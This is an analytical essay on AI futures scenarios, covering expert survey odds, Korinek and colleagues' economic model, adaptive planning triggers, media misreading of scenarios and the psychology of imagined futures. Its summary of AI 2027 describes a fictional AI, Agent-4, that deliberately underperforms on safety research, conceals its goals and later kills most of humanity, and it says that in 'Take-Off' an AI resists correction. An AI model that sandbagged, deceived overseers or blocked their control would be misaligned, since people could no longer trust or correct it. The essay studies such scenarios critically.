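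The institute plans to revise its odds when certain events occur, such as a serious safety incident or a METR time horizon above 24 hours, which makes inconvenient evidence harder to ignore. The odds will still be hard to score because the institute gives no numerical rule for deciding which projection as a whole has come true. It does give numerical markers for some of the drivers, such as annual production of more than 50,000 humanoid robots in "Continued Pace" and more than 100,000 in "Accelerated". The institute's advice depends less on the odds than their prominence suggests, since 19 of the 31 general measures it recommends apply in all three projections.

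### What the wording can change

The way a survey divides the future can also affect the answers. People who are unsure tend to start from an equal split between the categories on offer, a habit that psychologists call partition dependence. Suppose that someone really believes rapid progress has a 10% chance, but her answer is three quarters belief and one quarter equal split. With three categories, she says

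0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 33% ≈ 16%

If the survey divides "rapid" into "rapid" and "extremely rapid", those two now make up half of the four categories, and her combined answer becomes

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%

Her beliefs haven't changed. These numbers are invented. Karger and colleagues did not test different divisions, so nobody knows how large the effect was in their survey. A researcher could measure it by randomly assigning respondents to see either three or four categories.

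A second survey shows that the odds can differ considerably from one panel to another. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of the questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it surveys monthly. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, and slow progress 25%, compared with 40%. Superforecasters also gave slow progress much lower odds than in the main survey. The differences may reflect new evidence about AI, since the main survey had started four months earlier, or the fact that different people were asked. The economists' unconditional growth forecast for 2025–29 was 2.5% in both surveys.

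### Few respondents, and nothing to score yet

The samples are small and may be unrepresentative. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only about 3% completed the survey. Only two of the economists came from the especially well-known group. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers by experience and region to correct for this made little difference, but it can't correct for any unusual interest in AI among those who took part. The AI experts' forecast of 5.3% growth under rapid progress has a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 7%.

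The capability odds may be too cautious. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the survey's slow scenario, AI can do half of all freelance software jobs that take a person a day. METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon suggests that AI was approaching that level in February 2026, while the survey was still open. But METR's tasks are cleaner than freelance work, and the survey also required AI to be as cheap and reliable as a person.

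The growth forecasts have no track record yet. Superforecasters earned their title mostly in geopolitical tournaments, and success there is weak evidence of skill at forecasting the economy of 2050. The unconditional forecasts for 2025–29 will be easy to check in 2030, but at most one of the three conditional forecasts can be checked, because each assumes a different pace of AI progress. If progress is slow or moderate, the economists' forecasts for rapid progress can't be tested.

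## Can scenarios overlap, and can the world move from one to another?

Karger and colleagues made their respondents divide 100% between slow, moderate and rapid progress, so exactly one of the three had to come true. Most other scenario sets are looser. People who ask whether the scenarios in a set are "independent" may mean any of three questions:

- Can two of the scenarios both come true?
- Do the factors inside them, such as capability and adoption, vary separately, or do they tend to rise and fall together?
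- Can the world set out on the course of one scenario and end up on that of another?

The answers to these two questions can differ within a single work. The two endings of *AI 2027* can't both happen, but they share every event up to October 2027, so a world that followed the story could still reach either ending until then.

### What can be true at once

The Government Office for Science calls its five scenarios "not mutually exclusive". It expects the real future to include elements of each, and says the world could move from one into others. The complete narratives do exclude one another, though. For example, the best AI in 2030 outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in "Take-Off" but still struggles with open-ended work in "Slow Burn".

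Parts of different scenarios can coexist. Two American companies could hold nearly the whole market, as in "Transformation Economy", while allied countries agree on the safety standards of "Augmented Growth". Sectors could also resemble different scenarios in the same year, with hospitals restricting AI while banks give it entire projects.

Overlap does no harm when a department only wants to test a policy, and it may help the department find an awkward combination that would make the policy fail. It causes trouble once someone attaches odds. Suppose there is a 40% chance of mass unemployment from AI by 2030, a 30% chance of a security disaster and a 20% chance of both (these numbers are invented). The chance of at least one is

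40% + 30% − 20% = 50%

Someone who treated the two as separate scenarios and added them would get 70%.

### Factors that move together

The Government Office for Science says in its glossary that the uncertainties used to frame scenarios should be independent of each other. But it generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely adopted, because reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. The three British scenarios with a capability score of 3 or 5 have an adoption score of 4 or 5, while the two with a capability score of 1 have adoption scores of 1 and 3.

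These statements are compatible if "independent" only means that one score doesn't determine the other. For example, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" have equally capable AI but different levels of use. In statistics, two factors are independent only if knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. Capability and adoption probably aren't independent in this sense, which matters to anyone calculating odds. If very capable AI and wide use each have a 50% chance and are statistically independent, there is a 25% chance of very capable AI that few people use. If wide use instead follows high capability 80% of the time, that chance is 10%.

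The office says that restricted access and legal, organisational and cultural barriers could lead to such a world, in which AI might also displace fewer workers. But none of its five scenarios describes one.

This gap affects departments that build on the set. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high capability in its own version and studied how the health system would deploy and govern the technology. It started from "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", three scenarios with high adoption. It would need a different scenario to examine a health service that barely uses very capable AI.

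Korinek and colleagues link their factors even more tightly. Capability, diffusion and disruption increase together from the modest scenario to the extreme one. Seven inputs with three values each allow 3⁷, or 2,187, combinations, and the paper's main scenarios are three of them. Moving everything together shows the range of outcomes clearly, but it can give the impression that very capable AI must also be widely used and very disruptive.

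Changing one input shows how much depends on that link. The mixed case below has the extreme scenario's technology and the modest scenario's diffusion.

| | Substantial | Mixed | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected (m) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Diffusion (d) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Gain per task (a) | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average productivity gain (m × d × a) | 0.054 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
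| Human work done with AI (m × d) | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| Human work that AI takes over completely | 9% | 9% | 27% |

The productivity gain of 0.08 is one and a half times the gain in the substantial scenario and a third of the gain in the extreme one. AI takes over the same share of human work as in the substantial scenario. Job losses would probably be somewhat worse, because the extreme settings include no new tasks for people and make it harder to find work in another occupation. Still, a labour ministry prepared for the substantial scenario would be roughly prepared for this one, although the technology is far more advanced.

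The economy might not stay prepared. If diffusion later rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the economy would move to the extreme scenario even if AI didn't improve any further.

Korinek and colleagues tried a different mixture themselves. They kept the substantial scenario's values for capability, diffusion and gain per task, but used the extreme values for automation, new tasks and job search, and assumed that the supply of capital responds weakly to demand. GDP is then 7.2% above its no-AI path, while workers' total income falls by 4.3% of GDP, or about 7% of what they would otherwise have earned. In each of the three main scenarios, workers as a group earn slightly more than without AI. Weak capital supply alone would put labour income in the substantial scenario about 2% below its no-AI path, so the extreme values account for more than half of the change.

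In this mixture, fully compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain in GDP, compared with little more than a third in the extreme scenario. None of the main scenarios combines severe disruption with a small increase in output, so they leave out the case in which compensation is hardest to afford.

### One starting point, three paths

The three economic scenarios also overlap in time. They start from the same estimates of m and d for mid-2026 and separate gradually. Each of these two inputs follows an S-shaped curve, on which

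ln(x / (c − x))

rises by the same amount every year. Here x is the input and c is its ceiling, 62.4% of human work for m and 100% for d. The gain per task starts from slightly different values in the three scenarios. It stays fixed in the modest one and rises in a straight line in the other two. These rules give the following values for the average productivity gain, m × d × a:

| | Mid-2026 | Start of 2027 | Start of 2028 | Start of 2029 | Start of 2030 |
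|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Substantial | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.054 |
| Extreme | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.119 | 0.240 |

At the start of 2028, the gap between the modest and extreme scenarios is about a sixth of its size two years later. Korinek and colleagues find the same pattern in their full results, where the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

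They use this to interpret the labour market, where AI has had fairly muted effects so far, although its use has grown quickly. The economy could be in the modest scenario, where the effects stay small, or in the first months of a much more extreme one. They think nobody can yet rule out any of the three scenarios.

This is right, but the muted data don't support the extreme scenario either. Someone who gave it a 10% chance before seeing them should still give it about 10%, because such data were almost as likely under the extreme scenario as under the modest one. For a while, the level of GDP won't clearly show which scenario is under way either. In the extreme scenario, GDP is already about 16% above its no-AI path at the start of 2029, almost twice the gain that the substantial scenario reaches a year later. An economy 8% above that path could therefore be near the end of the substantial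 scenario or partway through the extreme one, depending on the date.

The inputs diverge a little sooner. At the start of 2028, diffusion is 14% in the modest scenario, 19% in the substantial one and 25% in the extreme one. A good survey of how often people use AI for the tasks it can do might distinguish the scenarios before unemployment figures could.

The British scenarios may be just as hard to tell apart at first, because AI could improve at much the same rate in several of them until 2028. Progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" only after 2028, and the most disruptive capabilities in "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" arrive in 2029.

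### How long a course lasts

A scenario with one steady course is less likely than it may seem. Suppose that each year the world has a 70% chance of staying on its present course. The chance that it does so for four years running is

0.7⁴ ≈ 24%

With a 90% chance each year, it would be 66%.

Where the world ends up also depends on whether it can return to a scenario it has left. In a simple example, progress is either slow or fast, and each year there is a 30% chance of switching from one to the other. A world that starts with slow progress has a 51% chance of having slow progress four years later, although in more than half of those cases it will have switched to fast progress and back. If the switch to fast progress can't be reversed, the chance of slow progress after four years falls to 24%.

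The 70% and 30% are invented, and the real chance of a change surely varies with events. It also depends on what each scenario includes. "Slow Burn" contains its own turning point in 2028, so if AI progress slowed that year, the world might still be following that scenario.

### Later turns in the British scenarios

For each scenario, the Government Office for Science adds an outlook to 2040, and several of these describe how one kind of world could turn into another:

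- In "Slow Burn", the slowdown suggests that transformative AI needs a fundamentally new design. Developers keep looking for one, and a sudden breakthrough could catch institutions off guard, although they might also have used the extra time to prepare.
- In "Augmented Growth", the legal and social reasons for keeping people involved in most tasks may weaken. Lasting unemployment could follow, which would make this world look more like "Transformation Economy".
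- In "Transformation Economy", AI could take over AI research completely and quickly become far better than human experts, as in "Take-Off".

Slow progress in 2030 therefore does not guarantee slow progress in 2035. A department that wound down its preparations because AI had fallen short of expectations would be poorly prepared if the breakthrough came.

Most of these changes lead to more capable AI or more disruption. One exception is in "Take-Off", where conflict over supply chains could cut off advanced components and slow progress. None of the outlooks gives probabilities, so they describe possible moves between scenarios but not how likely those moves are.

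### The branch point in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a decision, rather than a trend, determines which way the world goes. By the autumn of 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain depends on a system called Agent-4 for its research. The company's staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. Adding random noise to the system improves its results on some safety research, as though it had been holding back, and probes of its internal activity keep flagging topics such as deception. But the probes are prone to false alarms, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide how to respond.

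Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings from this point. In the race ending, the committee lets development continue, the American government deploys the AI throughout the military and the civil service, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning they can read. OpenBrain then builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee, which uses its power mostly for good.

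AI 2027 has two endings that branch from the same point. The race ending was written first, as the one that seemed most plausible. The slowdown ending was then written to show what seemed the most likely way for people to stay in control from that point. AI 2027 favors the decision to slow down but doesn't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

In his AXRP interview, Lifland says the team also wanted to avoid seeming too sure of the race ending. They tried to write a longer slowdown, for the case in which a few months are too short to make AI safe, but couldn't find international politics that would make it realistic. This is one team's experience of writing fiction, so it's weak evidence about what governments could achieve. The good ending depends on luck as well as on the committee's choice, because the researchers happen to solve the problem in the little time they have.

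The size of OpenBrain's lead matters a great deal here. A one-month pause would use up half of a two-month lead. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain, so the same pause would use up the whole lead. That scenario also reconsiders the slowdown ending's assumption that OpenBrain would simply shut Agent-4 down.

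Some of the people behind *AI 2027* now want governments to change course deliberately, and earlier than in the scenario. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they proposed in July that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", under which companies in several countries would develop superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Such an agreement would move the branch point to a time when each side would lose less by pausing, but governments would have to act on even weaker evidence of danger than the fictional committee had.

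### Which moves can governments and companies undo?

Companies can slow training down or speed it up. During 2026 they paused some training and resumed it within weeks. But they can't reverse the release of an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it. If a released model turned out to be dangerous, its developer could stop distributing it but couldn't recall the existing copies. A world that had moved towards "Open Frontier" could restrict later models, but the earlier ones would still be in circulation.

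AI adoption becomes harder to reverse over time. A firm that tries AI for a month can go back to its old methods. In the "Transformation Economy" scenario, entry-level recruitment has collapsed in many sectors and experienced staff are leaving the workforce, so firms that wanted people back would first have to train them. Even in the milder "Augmented Growth", many workers depend on AI so completely that they struggle when it fails.

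The hardest transition to reverse is giving control of critical systems to AI that conceals its goals, as happens in "Take-Off" and in the race ending of *AI 2027*. To reverse it, people would have to notice the problem and still have the power to correct it, and in both stories the AI works to prevent that.

A government that is unsure which scenario it is in therefore has a reason to delay irreversible steps while it learns more. Firms and patients lose the benefits in the meantime, and a rival country may not wait. But the government can end a mistaken delay whenever the evidence improves, while no change of policy can reverse a loss of control.

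### Plans that change with the evidence

Water managers have worked on a similar problem for longer. A dike or a barrier lasts for generations, and nobody knows how much the sea will rise in that time. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a planning method for this problem and applies it to the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. The paper argues that a fixed plan, whether designed for the most likely future or for a range of plausible ones, is likely to fail if the future turns out differently. It proposes committing to some actions now and preparing others for later.

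The method uses a few terms:

- A signpost is information that planners track to see whether the plan still meets the conditions for success.
- A trigger is a critical value of a signpost, beyond which they take a further action that they have specified in advance.
- An adaptation tipping point is the point at which an action no longer meets the plan's objectives.
- The date of that tipping point is the action's sell-by date, which differs between scenarios.

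To estimate sell-by dates, planners test each action in many scenarios that unfold year by year. A rough estimate is enough, such as 50 years on average, with a range of 40 to 60. They then draw a map like a metro map, where each line is an action and the transfer stations show where they can switch to another.

In one illustration by Haasnoot and colleagues, current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and planners can choose between four actions. Actions A and D work for the rest of the century in every scenario. Action B fails after about five years, so planners would then have to switch to another action. Action C also works for the rest of the century, except in one scenario, where they would have to switch to A, B or D. A scorecard gives the costs and side effects of each route. If C is much cheaper than A, planners might reasonably start with C, provided that this doesn't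 close off the other actions, which Haasnoot and colleagues call a lock-in.

This approach suits AI better than a choice between five fixed scenarios because it assumes that conditions will change and that policy is one of the things that change them. The evidence that it leads to better decisions is limited. Haasnoot and colleagues offer their Dutch plan as a first test and point out that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, because no one can observe how the Netherlands would have fared under a different plan.

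AI also moves much faster than the problems a water authority plans for, where decades may pass between a warning and a tipping point. A warning about AI has to come early enough for a government to act, and the economic model by Korinek and colleagues shows how hard that could be. Suppose a labour ministry decides to build a new benefits system once diffusion passes a certain level. The table gives the month in which diffusion would pass that level in each scenario.

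| Diffusion passes | Extreme | Substantial | Modest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | November 2026 | January 2027 | October 2027 |
| 20% | August 2027 | Early 2028 | January 2030 |

A trigger at 13% would start construction in all three scenarios within a year, so it hardly distinguishes between them. A trigger at 20% does distinguish between them, but if the system takes three years to build, it would be ready in August 2030 in the extreme scenario, after unemployment had passed 11.9%. Real surveys would add to the delay, and they don't measure diffusion directly. The ministry would do better to start on the slow parts, such as legislation and computer systems, without waiting for a trigger, and use the signpost to decide how generous the benefits should be and when to pay them.

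### Would anyone see the triggers in time?

Sarma and colleagues at RAND suggest that governments should revise any plan that assumes AGI is far away if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research.

Tests of time horizons should give some warning of the software trigger. The horizon was 12 hours in February 2026. It would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in January 2027 if it doubled every four months, or in August 2027 if it doubled every 196 days. But METR's older tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and a system that succeeds half the time may not count as able to complete two-week projects. Officials would probably learn that AI was close to the threshold, then disagree for months about whether AI had crossed it.

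The research trigger is more directly relevant to a sudden acceleration, but outsiders can hardly see it. Sarma and colleagues say that the leading AI companies are best placed to track how much of their own research AI does. They also expect that each company will hesitate to share these figures alone, for fear of competitors, regulators and bad publicity. They propose common standards, which the companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could help arrange. The term "substantially automated" would need a definition, since AI could do most of the tasks in a project while people still spent most of their time on the few that determined its success.

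Assessments and inspections may also be too slow. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time. In *AI 2027*, the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, roughly a fifth of that time. An inspection that began only after a trigger could easily finish too late to be useful, so inspectors would need standing access.

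Even a trigger that everyone sees may not lead to action. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating their indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance once they are reached, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. The committee in *AI 2027* has the same difficulty, since it receives the warning in time but still has to decide whether to believe it.

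Haasnoot and colleagues, by contrast, attach a specified action to every trigger, although that action can be a reassessment of the whole plan. The two approaches are therefore fairly close, because Sarma and colleagues mainly want their triggers to start a reassessment. Sarma and colleagues' caution makes sense for drastic measures such as halting the deployment of a widely used system, where a false alarm would do real damage. It is less convincing for cheap steps that a government can easily reverse. A government could commit now that, once an indicator passes its threshold, it will monitor monthly instead of yearly, send inspectors into the leading companies and require a ministerial decision within 30 days. A false alarm would then waste some money and officials' time.

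## Do readers take scenarios as predictions?

Korinek and colleagues say in their introduction that their economic scenarios "are not predictions" and have no probabilities attached. Most people who heard of the scenarios learned about them from the news, so they probably never saw that sentence.

### Twelve reports on one paper

Twelve news reports on the paper from September 2026 make a small convenience sample. Their headlines fall into three groups:

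- Five featured the extreme scenario: NDTV Profit ("One In Five Jobs Gone By 2030"), The National, Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030*, Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) and Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?*.
- Four described the work as a prediction, a forecast, a warning or a shock: Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030*, Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026), the Romanian agency Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic* ("shock scenarios") and the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita's *Wiadomo kto zapłaci za rewolucję AI. Anthropic opublikował szokujące prognozy* ("shocking forecasts").
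- Three were neutral: Brown's for Axios, NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) and, in Fortune, Nolan's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

At least six of the twelve reports said that the scenarios weren't forecasts, or that Anthropic hadn't said which was more likely. Three of those six (NDTV Profit, Tom's Guide and Business Today) featured the extreme case in the headline. Readers saw the disclaimer only if they read past the headline. The twelve reports weren't selected at random, so they can't show how common this was in the coverage as a whole, and they don't show what readers believed.

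Several outlets also made the extreme case sound worse than it was. The National opened with "more than one in five" white-collar workers unemployed, although the article later gives the figure as 17.9%. The writer may have confused it with the 21.5% fall in cognitive employment. NDTV Profit corrected its headline in the text, explaining that the 21.5% doesn't refer to all jobs. Cognitive occupations employ 62% of workers, so the loss is about 13% of all jobs, before counting new ones elsewhere. Rzeczpospolita reported that cognitive wages would fall "below zero", but the paper puts them 11.5% below their no-AI path. Gizmodo reported unemployment of nearly 30%, which is the online tool's result at its most extreme settings, rather than the 11.9% in the extreme scenario.

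Anthropic caused some of the confusion. It says on its web page that an economy growing 15% a year would double every four and a half years, and at least four of the twelve reports repeated this. But the simulated economy reaches that rate only in its final year, so it never doubles. Anthropic also invites visitors to the page to "make your own predictions", and says that around 10% of survey respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario. Readers could easily mistake that share of respondents for a 10% chance that the scenario will happen.

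Anthropic's leaders do make forecasts, which makes the disclaimer harder to believe, and people who have heard them may reasonably wonder whether the company considers one of its scenarios more likely than the others. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, warned about AI's effect on white-collar jobs in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Mediafax reminded its readers that he had said unemployment could reach 10–20%, a range that includes the extreme scenario's 11.9%. Jack Clark, a co-founder, told NPR that AI would improve very fast but spread more slowly than people think, which would make the extreme scenario less likely.

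When authors give no odds, journalists and critics tend to supply them. Nolan set the scenarios against an essay in which the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss predictions of double-digit growth within a decade. Moll lists five conditions for an explosion in growth:

- Automation spreads much faster than it ever has before.
- People keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap.
- Demand is large enough to absorb the extra output.
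- No major AI-related cyber incident destroys trust and investment.
- AI starts to improve itself by automating research.

This is a good argument against a forecast, but it doesn't refute a scenario, because a scenario's authors can assume that the conditions hold. Korinek and colleagues do assume several of them. But readers want to know how likely the extreme case is, and Nolan wrote in response that the data so far seem to point to a slower course.

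Other economists now expect readers to mistake their scenarios for predictions. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a model in which better AI first makes firms smaller but, past a threshold, suddenly favours one giant AI firm. Its authors write in a footnote that they "take pains to emphasize throughout the paper" that such scenarios aren't empirical forecasts, though a journalist in a hurry could miss the footnote.

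### A delay that was partly a change of measure

*AI 2027* was a forecast, but many people misunderstood what it predicted. In January 2026, after a round of articles about its new model, the AI Futures Project listed errors in coverage by the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post. Some had implied that the group was once confident AGI or a similar milestone would arrive in 2027. Four had compared the old mode, the single most likely year, with a new date based on median inputs, as if the forecast had moved by the whole difference. That comparison would show a delay even if nobody had changed their mind, because the medians were later than the mode from the start.

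The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and that 2034 was the new date for superintelligence. Superintelligence arrives in 2027 in *AI 2027*, so the delay appeared to be about seven years. But Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by three and a half. Those medians are for AGI rather than superintelligence, but that doesn't explain most of the difference.

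The article was right that the forecasts had moved later. It also noted that 2027 was only a "most likely" guess and quoted Kokotajlo saying that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start. As with Anthropic's disclaimer, readers had to read far enough to find the correct account. The AI Futures Project accepts part of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

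### A story and the stock market

Investors may have reacted to a scenario too. On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, an American investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a memo written as if in June 2028. In it, AI has replaced so many office workers that unemployment is above 10%, and the American stock market has fallen by more than a third. Citrini stated at the start that the memo was a scenario and not a prediction. American shares fell the next day, including those of software, payment and delivery companies that do badly in the story, and many news organisations linked the fall to the memo.

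The evidence for that link is weak. Investors also had news about American tariffs to consider that day. IBM's shares fell by about 13%, but Anthropic had just announced that its AI could help to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old computer language that is important to IBM's business. A single day's prices aren't enough to separate the memo's effect from the effects of other news. Comparing companies named in the memo with similar companies it left out would provide better evidence, although other news might still have affected the two groups differently.

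Even if the memo did move prices, investors needn't have taken it as a prediction. Suppose the crisis would cut a company's value by 60%, and reading the memo raises an investor's estimate of its probability from 2% to 7%. The shares are then worth about

0.05 × 60% = 3%

less to her, although she still thinks the crisis very unlikely.

### What happens when people imagine a future

Imagining an event can make people think it more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll asked people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than the others did. Carroll found a similar effect for a college football team's next season. The usual explanation is that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily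 they can picture it.

Imagining can also change what people do. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) told some householders in Arizona about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying those benefits. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second.

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, but the effect can reverse when the event is hard to imagine. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues, students tried to imagine catching an invented disease. Those who read about concrete, familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who struggled to picture vague symptoms thought they were less likely to. A vivid story about an unemployed programmer may therefore make mass unemployment seem more likely to readers, while an abstract account of superintelligence may make superintelligence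 seem less likely.

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely, even when the detail logically makes it less likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman report an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it requires an invasion as well as the suspension. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made the scenario more believable.

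Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises more directly and describes the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked experts on Canada and Japan to work through many possible futures for those countries, including the secession of Quebec, and to judge how likely the various outcomes were. The experts found something believable in so many of the stories that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over one. The effect was stronger among "foxes", his term for experts who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Foxes usually forecast better, but here their open-mindedness made them more willing to accept each story.

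These experiments suggest that scenarios can raise the odds people give to the events in them, but don't necessarily make people expect those events. The analysts who overrated the Polish story still gave it less than a 1% chance. Most of the experiments also used only a few sentences or a short exercise, so they are weak evidence of how a long narrative such as *AI 2027* affects readers. Researchers don't appear to have run a comparable experiment with AI scenarios yet.

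### How a high case became "business as usual"

Specialists, too, can come to treat an extreme scenario as the expected one, as many climate researchers did with RCP8.5. It was the highest of four greenhouse gas pathways that climate modellers published in 2011, numbered by how much extra energy the planet would be absorbing in 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP8.5 assumed a large population, slow technological progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. It was at the high end of the scenarios without climate policy, but many researchers took the absence of policy to mean that it showed where the world was heading, and called it "business as usual". It was also practical to use, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a climate model.

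In a January 2020 *Nature* comment, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to treating the emissions pathway RCP8.5 as business as usual. RCP8.5 required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, although global coal use had stopped growing quickly. They estimated that existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. They still saw a use for the pathway if researchers labelled it an unlikely worst case.

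Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They calculated that total CO2 emissions from 2005 to 2020 had been within 1% of the pathway, and argued that it remained the best match until mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that RCP8.5 was a poor guide to emissions from fossil fuels over the coming decades. Other defenders point out that warming may release carbon from soils and permafrost, so greenhouse gases could reach high levels even if people emit less than RCP8.5 assumes. That is a good reason to study a high scenario, but not to treat it as the expected outcome.

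The closest parallel with AI is how one climate scenario came to be labelled a baseline. The 2011 climate pathways had no probabilities attached, like Anthropic's scenarios, and the most dramatic one gave the clearest results. Zvi Mowshowitz worries that something similar is happening in AI, where some commentators now seem to treat superintelligence in 2027 as their baseline.

The comparison fails in other ways. Climate researchers themselves made RCP8.5 the baseline over years of published work, whereas economists haven't adopted Anthropic's extreme scenario as theirs, and it is prominent mainly because of headlines. RCP8.5 also proved too high, because coal use grew more slowly than it assumed. In AI, the lowest scenarios have been the least accurate, and the time horizon had already passed the OECD's stall scenario by the month it was published. The history of RCP8.5 is therefore a warning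 about how scenarios are labeled, but it gives no reason to expect fast AI scenarios to prove exaggerated.

### Which remedies have been tested?

The best-tested remedy is to state the odds in numbers. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave people sentences from IPCC reports that contained terms such as "very likely", which the IPCC defines as a probability above 90%. Readers tended to interpret such terms as much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the range next to the term reduced the gap. Budescu's team found the same in a later study in 24 countries. British officials could add numbers now to the predictions in their key findings, where they write "likely" without one.

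Numbers can also mislead readers. *Projecting Confidence* (2020), by Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes, found that Americans shown a candidate's forecast chance of winning an election were more certain of the result than those shown the equivalent forecast of the vote share. A headline writer could turn a published 10% chance of the extreme scenario into a warning that Anthropic expects it.

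Asking people to think in whole numbers of cases helps with some conjunction errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group a higher figure, which is impossible. Among those asked instead how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made the mistake. But this doesn't always work. Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) used such counts with 1,032 participants in a replication of a later study. The error persisted for Linda, a fictional woman whose description suits a feminist. They found no error to remove for James, the other fictional person in the study.

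The simplest way to avoid the totals above 100% that Tetlock found is to make people divide 100% between all the scenarios at once, as Karger and colleagues did. People may still divide it poorly, because their answers may depend on how many categories they see.

The evidence for presenting several cases is more mixed. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments with transport planners judging long-range investments. After working with one scenario, planners tended to rate an investment higher if it would be useful in that scenario and lower if it wouldn't. Using several scenarios didn't make them more or less confident overall, but it did lead them to prefer more flexible investments. These results support giving planners more than one scenario, but they are weaker evidence for doing the same with newspaper readers, who don't spend a day working with scenarios in a workshop.

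Giving scenarios equal prominence in the original publication doesn't ensure balanced coverage. Korinek and colleagues gave their three scenarios similar treatment, but five of the twelve headlines still featured the most extreme one. Editors choose what is most striking, so a publisher who wants balance would probably have to put all three results in the sentence journalists are most likely to copy.

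Many scenario planners also advise against including a middle case, because readers may assume it is the most likely. The advice is plausible but rests mostly on practitioners' experience. The OECD's four scenarios have no single middle case, but Anthropic's three do. Tom's Guide and NDTV Profit both told readers that the public's answers were close to Anthropic's middle scenario. Nobody knows how many readers concluded from this that the middle scenario was the most likely.

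Anthropic could find out fairly cheaply whether readers take scenarios as predictions. In its next public survey, it could randomly assign respondents to read the extreme scenario alone, all three scenarios, all three with odds, or nothing, and then ask everyone how likely they think 12% unemployment is by 2030.
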